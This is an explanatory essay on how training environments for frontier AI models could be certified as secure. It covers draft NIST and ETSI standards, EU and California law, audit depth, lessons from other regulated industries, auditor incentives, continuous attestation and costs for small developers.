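A certifier of training environments would need a standard written for AI clusters. The draft by Guo and Tomlinson, which NIST published in July 2026, is an early step towards one in the United States. NIST accepted comments on it until 25 September, and private companies can follow it voluntarily.

Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" on shared machines. Tenants want their data kept private, model owners want their weights protected, and the data centre operator has to defend itself against code from both. The draft recommends "zero trust", meaning every user, device and program has to keep proving that it has permission, even inside the network. It also recommends trusted execution environments and monitoring how tenants use the machines and how their processes communicate.

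This is sensible advice, but a certifier couldn't pass or fail a cluster on it. For example, the draft doesn't specify how often a program has to prove it has permission, or how much leakage between tenants is acceptable. It includes air gaps and traffic limits as options for some data centres, but doesn't make a dedicated cluster a general requirement.

The draft also leaves out the building, the staff, the supply chain, and the power and cooling systems, which a related project will cover. A certificate based on the draft alone would not cover the guards and locks that help protect a server's signing key.

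Voluntary guidance from NIST can become compulsory through contracts, as the law firm Wiley points out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert republished by Mondaq. US government contractors already have to apply an earlier NIST catalogue of security controls, and some purchases require NIST's guidance on suppliers. Wiley expects that a final version of NIST's draft data-centre guidance could enter contracts the same way. Wiley notes that the draft describes security as a shared responsibility but emphasises the operator's duties more than those of tenants and model owners.

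The European specification is closer to something a certifier could use. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026) is meant for people who design platforms in data centres and smaller sites near users. ETSI (2026) announced it as a security baseline for platforms that host training and inference.

According to Help Net Security, the specification calls for isolation between users and workloads on shared accelerators, separate encryption keys for each tenant, and decryption tied to particular hardware. It prohibits remote access to root accounts, which have full control of a machine. Platforms must also protect AI-related logs from alteration or deletion and support secure boot, which helps detect altered system software.

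A certifier could test several of these requirements. It could run a job as one tenant that fills a GPU's memory with a known pattern, end the job, then start another as a second tenant and search the memory for the pattern. It could also try to open the first tenant's checkpoint with the second tenant's key, and try to log in remotely as root.

Isolation is harder to test completely. A GPU that passes the memory test may still let two tenants communicate through timing. A strict standard would have to cap the rate of such leaks, and the cap would need to be far lower to protect cryptographic keys than to protect weights.

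Following the specification is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. ETSI gives no warranty that the specification is technically sufficient or conforms to any law, so developers can't assume that a platform built to it meets their legal duties.

The draft standard for SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, aims much higher but has no legal force of its own. Protection at that level is difficult to certify because nobody can stage a real attack by one of the most capable states as a test. A certifier could hire skilled attackers and fail any cluster they broke into, but a better team might still get into a cluster that passed.

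### Rules about equipment or rules about results

A standard can specify what equipment to use or what result to achieve. Mitch and colleagues illustrate the difference with a university building that holds dangerous chemicals. Requiring a fence makes little sense on an open campus. If the rule instead requires the university to keep intruders away from the chemicals, the university can put better locks on that building.

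A rule about equipment in an AI cluster might prohibit two tenants from using the same host. The certifier could check much of this in the scheduler's records. The rule would be easy to understand, but it would force the hospital that fine-tunes a model on rented GPUs to pay for a separate host, even if attested hardware protected the hospital better against the operator's staff.

A rule about results might instead require that no other tenant or administrator can read the data. The developer could meet it with a dedicated cluster, attested hardware or both, and would have to explain its choice in a security plan. The certifier would need enough expertise to judge the plan, and two certifiers might reach different decisions about the same plan.

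The US programme for chemical plants combined both approaches. It selected plants by the quantities of dangerous chemicals they held, then required them to meet 18 security goals but let them choose how. A similar rule for AI could use a compute threshold and the type of work to decide which runs it covers, then let the developer choose how to isolate them. This seems better than requiring a dedicated cluster in every case, provided the regulator can afford to hire people who understand the alternatives.

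### Who could make developers comply

The European Union's AI Act covers the training environment more directly than most rules. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission can demand information and impose fines. Developers can also sign a voluntary code of practice, which gives more detail and which they can use to show that they comply with the Act.

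Neither the Act nor the code requires a dedicated cluster or a certificate for each run. A developer therefore has considerable freedom in how it protects the infrastructure, and the Commission has to judge whether that protection is adequate.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act deals more with procedures. It requires large frontier developers to publish, among other things, how they secure weights they haven't released. A false public statement could make a developer legally liable, but the Act doesn't require an outside auditor to inspect the cluster.

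Two other California bills, both from 2025, dealt with auditors and certifiers. As introduced, AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register would help a hospital find out who had signed a certificate, but it wouldn't define what the auditor had to examine in a cluster.

The original version of SB 813 proposed that the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits. This would give developers a strong reason to seek a certificate, but also make lenient certifiers more attractive. The protection would make sense only if the state closely supervised the certifiers and withdrew approval from careless ones.

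Mitch and colleagues describe three possible US systems in more detail. In the strictest, Congress would require developers above a training-compute threshold to meet security standards. A new institute in the Department of Commerce would inspect those developers, read their quarterly risk reports and have government teams try to break in. It could fine a developer or suspend its operations.

A milder system would apply only to developers that sell to the federal government. They would need an authorisation based on an outside assessment, with stricter requirements for more sensitive uses, and could lose it if they stopped complying. In the third system, companies would set up a consortium with its own standards. A member would first assess itself, then undergo an outside audit. A committee would review the result and list the companies that passed in a public register.

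Mitch and colleagues expect the compulsory system to achieve the most security and compliance but also to burden companies the most. They rate the consortium "medium-low" on both security and compliance, because companies could choose not to join and members might set easy rules to attract other companies. These ratings are informed judgements, since none of the three systems exists.

All three systems aim to protect models from theft, misuse or compromise. They could give a government good reason to believe that a cluster was secure, but a hospital could not necessarily use them to find out whether a particular model had learned from patient records. That would require a certificate for the training run as well.

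### How deep an audit goes

Two auditors can check the same requirement with very different degrees of care. One might read the developer's description of its network, while the other might log in to the switches and try to send a message outside the network.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US organisation that promotes outside audits of frontier developers, has proposed four assurance levels to express this difference. They range from time-limited audits to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the developer.

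An assurance level describes how confident the auditor can be in a conclusion, while a RAND security level describes which attackers a developer can withstand. A useful certificate would give both, because a superficial audit might conclude that a cluster meets a high security level, and a thorough one might show with little doubt that it meets a low one. The certificate would also name the cluster and dates it covers, so that the developer could not use a thorough audit of one site to advertise models it trained at another.

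The higher assurance levels would depend on methods that are still under development. Continuously verifying a developer that might lie about its own machines requires something like independently controlled gateways, repeatable training or sealed chips. Until such methods work at full scale, a certifier shouldn't offer that level of assurance for a frontier run.

### What happened in other industries

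Mitch and colleagues compared US compliance systems in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Their evidence supports outside inspection more clearly than any particular kind of certificate.

A nuclear power plant can't operate without a licence, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can change, suspend or revoke. The plant's operator has to report performance figures and events that could compromise security. The commission concentrates its inspections on plants with repeated or serious problems, and it publishes its enforcement actions. A similar licence for frontier training would be much harder to ignore than a voluntary certificate, but the regulator would need the authority to stop a training run.

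The chemical programme shows how such a system can decay. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk plant, but an independent review found that the government hadn't reviewed or updated the programme's cybersecurity guidance in more than ten years, and some plants considered it irrelevant. The programme's legal authority expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce the rules.

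In health care, the regulator at first relied mainly on organisations' self-assessments. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread failures, and many organisations lacked basic protection for electronic records. The Department of Defense also let contractors certify their own cybersecurity, and audits in 2019 found that some had not set up multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. Many contractors now need an outside assessment before they can win a contract.

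These two cases are good evidence against accepting a frontier developer's word alone. The contractors already had a contractual duty to comply, and many of the failures involved ordinary precautions much simpler than isolating thousands of AI agents.

Outside checks can fail too. Merchants and banks that handle payment cards follow an industry standard, and automated scanners look for weaknesses in their networks. Researchers found that some scanners missed known flaws, so companies received certificates despite serious weaknesses. If a certifier used one standard scanner for AI clusters, it could miss the same flaws at every site.

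The regulator also needs enough staff. The US health-privacy rules cover more than a million organisations, but at one point the responsible office had only 60 investigators, about one for every 17,000 organisations. Frontier AI would be much easier to cover. If ten developers had three large clusters each, 60 investigators would allow two per site. But it would be hard to find 60 people with the right skills, since the developers also want to hire them.

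Delay can undermine a certification scheme even when the standard is good. FedRAMP struggled to process all the cloud companies that applied, and some government agencies used unauthorised services instead of waiting. An AI developer facing a six-month queue might start training without a certificate, or move the run to a country that doesn't require one.

These comparisons don't establish which system worked best, because Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on how secure the covered organisations actually were. Audits often revealed whether companies had followed the rules, which is easier to measure than how many attacks the rules prevented.

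### Comparable evidence and market pressure

Competition is one reason to certify training environments. A developer that spends money and time on isolation may fall behind one that doesn't, and outsiders may be unable to tell the two apart. Mitch and colleagues warn that AI companies could underinvest in security if they believe their competitors are doing so. A common standard would let a careful developer prove that it has taken precautions and give others a reason to match them.

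Buyers could add to the pressure. If a government or a large group of hospitals bought only models trained in certified environments, a developer could weigh the cost of isolation against a specific amount of lost business. The electricity industry's experience suggests that goodwill is less reliable than this kind of pressure. Not every company complied with the industry's voluntary standards, and the industry body itself asked for legal powers, which Congress granted in 2005.

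Market pressure works less well when the harm would fall on someone other than the buyer. A hospital cares about its patients' records, but it may not pay extra to keep a foreign state from stealing the model's weights. Most of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on people who never bought anything from the developer. Customers may therefore be able to push developers to certify their data handling, but governments will probably have to require protection against theft and dangerous agents.

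### Checklists and paid auditors

Security experts interviewed by Mitch and colleagues worried that companies would treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise. A developer could reserve the right hosts, collect the required signatures and still leave open a connection that the checklist didn't cover. OpenAI's package proxy would have been easy to miss in this way because it was a permitted connection.

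Rules that specify results can reduce this problem, especially if auditors test them by attacking the cluster. But a checklist still has some value. Even a simple one would include multifactor authentication, and the defence contractors that lacked it would have been safer with it. A certifier could use a checklist for basic precautions and spend most of its time looking for routes the list doesn't cover.

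An auditor paid by the developer also has a reason to be lenient. Suppose an auditor expects to earn $5 million from a client over the next few years and would lose the contract by refusing a certificate. If a regulator has a 5% chance of discovering that the auditor ignored a serious flaw, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million to outweigh those fees. If rechecking more sites raises that chance to 50%, a penalty of just over $10 million would be enough.

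The developer could instead pay into a common fund, and a regulator could choose the auditor and set the fee. This would remove much of the pressure on the auditor to please the developer, though an auditor hoping to work for the developer later might still be lenient.

Auditors who also give advice face another conflict of interest. In many of the systems that Mitch and colleagues studied, auditors helped organisations understand the rules and close gaps. This can improve security faster than just refusing certification, but an auditor who designed a cluster's defences will be reluctant to find fault with them. The simplest solution is to keep the people who advise on a cluster from also deciding whether to certify it.

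### When the software changes every week

An annual certificate suits a building better than training software, because the software can change much more often. If a developer changes it every week, the version the certifier examined may be in use for only one week of the year.

Suppose each weekly change has a 1% chance of breaking a requirement. Over 52 changes, the chance of at least one break is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%. If the certifier came back every 13 weeks, the chance of a break between visits would be about 12%. More frequent visits would reduce it further, but a team that changes its code every day would soon need a permanent on-site certifier.

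Guo and Tomlinson write that traditional audits rely on snapshots, while AI needs automatic, real-time records wherever a system handles the data. They recommend building continuous monitoring and compliance checks into a data centre from the start. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which it presented as support for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. The proof may strengthen the case against permanent certificates, but a regulator still has to decide what to monitor in a particular cluster.

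One solution is a certificate that depends on attestation. The certifier examines the software and signs a list of approved measurements. Throughout the training run, the hosts send signed reports to a monitoring service, which compares them with the list. If a host starts an unapproved version, the service suspends the certificate until the certifier reviews the change. A hospital can then check whether the certificate was valid for the whole run, not just on the day of an inspection.

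Only changes to the part of the software that handles keys, network connections and logs should trigger a suspension, so that suspensions stay rare. If one change in ten affected that part, the chance of a break over a year would fall from 41% to about 5%, assuming the requirement depended on nothing else. Researchers could no longer open a new connection whenever they wanted, but that restriction is useful in itself.

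Continuous attestation reports can still be forged, and hashes can't detect physical security lapses, such as a guard leaving a door open. The parts of a certificate should therefore expire at different times. The certifier could inspect the building once a year, check the list of administrators every month, and require a new certification decision whenever the protected software changes.

The certifier also needs to use some judgement about suspensions. An urgent security patch changes the software, and a developer shouldn't have to choose between running software with a known flaw and losing its certificate. The certifier could allow the patch for a few days while it reviews the change. It would have to limit how often the developer used this exception, or the developer might label every new version an urgent patch.

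### Keeping secrets from the certifier

A thorough auditor may see a list of the cluster's weak points and training methods that took years to develop. If the same auditor worked for several developers, its files would be a very attractive target for spies.

The auditor can reduce this risk by doing the work at the developer's site and taking away only its conclusions. It can also divide the work so that nobody sees a complete training method. The public certificate would state the requirement, the dates and the result, and only the developer and perhaps the regulator would keep the detailed list of flaws.

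Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually reduce how much the auditor has to see, but for now the auditor needs access to some secrets. If a developer refuses all access, the public has to rely on the developer's own account, and self-reporting worked poorly under the health and defence rules.

Secrecy can also let a careless auditor go undetected for years if nobody outside ever sees the evidence. A second auditor could review a random selection of the files on site, which would put fewer secrets at risk than publishing all the files.

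### What small companies would pay

Certification can favour large companies because much of the cost doesn't depend on a company's size. Mitch and colleagues report that businesses with fewer than 50 employees often see the security rules for US defence work as a serious barrier, and some give up such work. The costs continue after the first assessment because businesses have to keep updating their systems, plans and training. The government offers free advice and training, which helps but doesn't replace a full-time security team.

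Fairly Trained charges according to revenue. A company earning less than $100,000 a year pays $650 in its first year, and one earning more than $10 million pays $6,500. Small companies can still pay a larger share of their revenue. The fee is 1.3% for a company earning $50,000 and less than 0.065% for one earning more than $10 million. These fees pay for reviewing a written submission. Inspecting a cluster and attacking its network would cost far more, so a sliding scale would need a subsidy from large developers or the government.

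Small developers that rent their machines could share much of the cost of certification. If a cloud company paid $500,000 for a facility audit and split the cost equally among 50 customers, each would pay $10,000 and then need only a smaller assessment of its own program and data. The cloud company would have to tell customers which protections to set up themselves, because certifying the facility wouldn't protect a checkpoint that a customer left in public storage.

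A rule could also exempt small runs that pose little danger. A university training a modest model shouldn't need government teams to test its cluster by attacking it. If the model used tools, the university might have to put the sandboxes on separate hosts and publish its own security statement. That statement would deserve less confidence than an outside certificate, but it may be enough if a failure would do little harm to anyone else.
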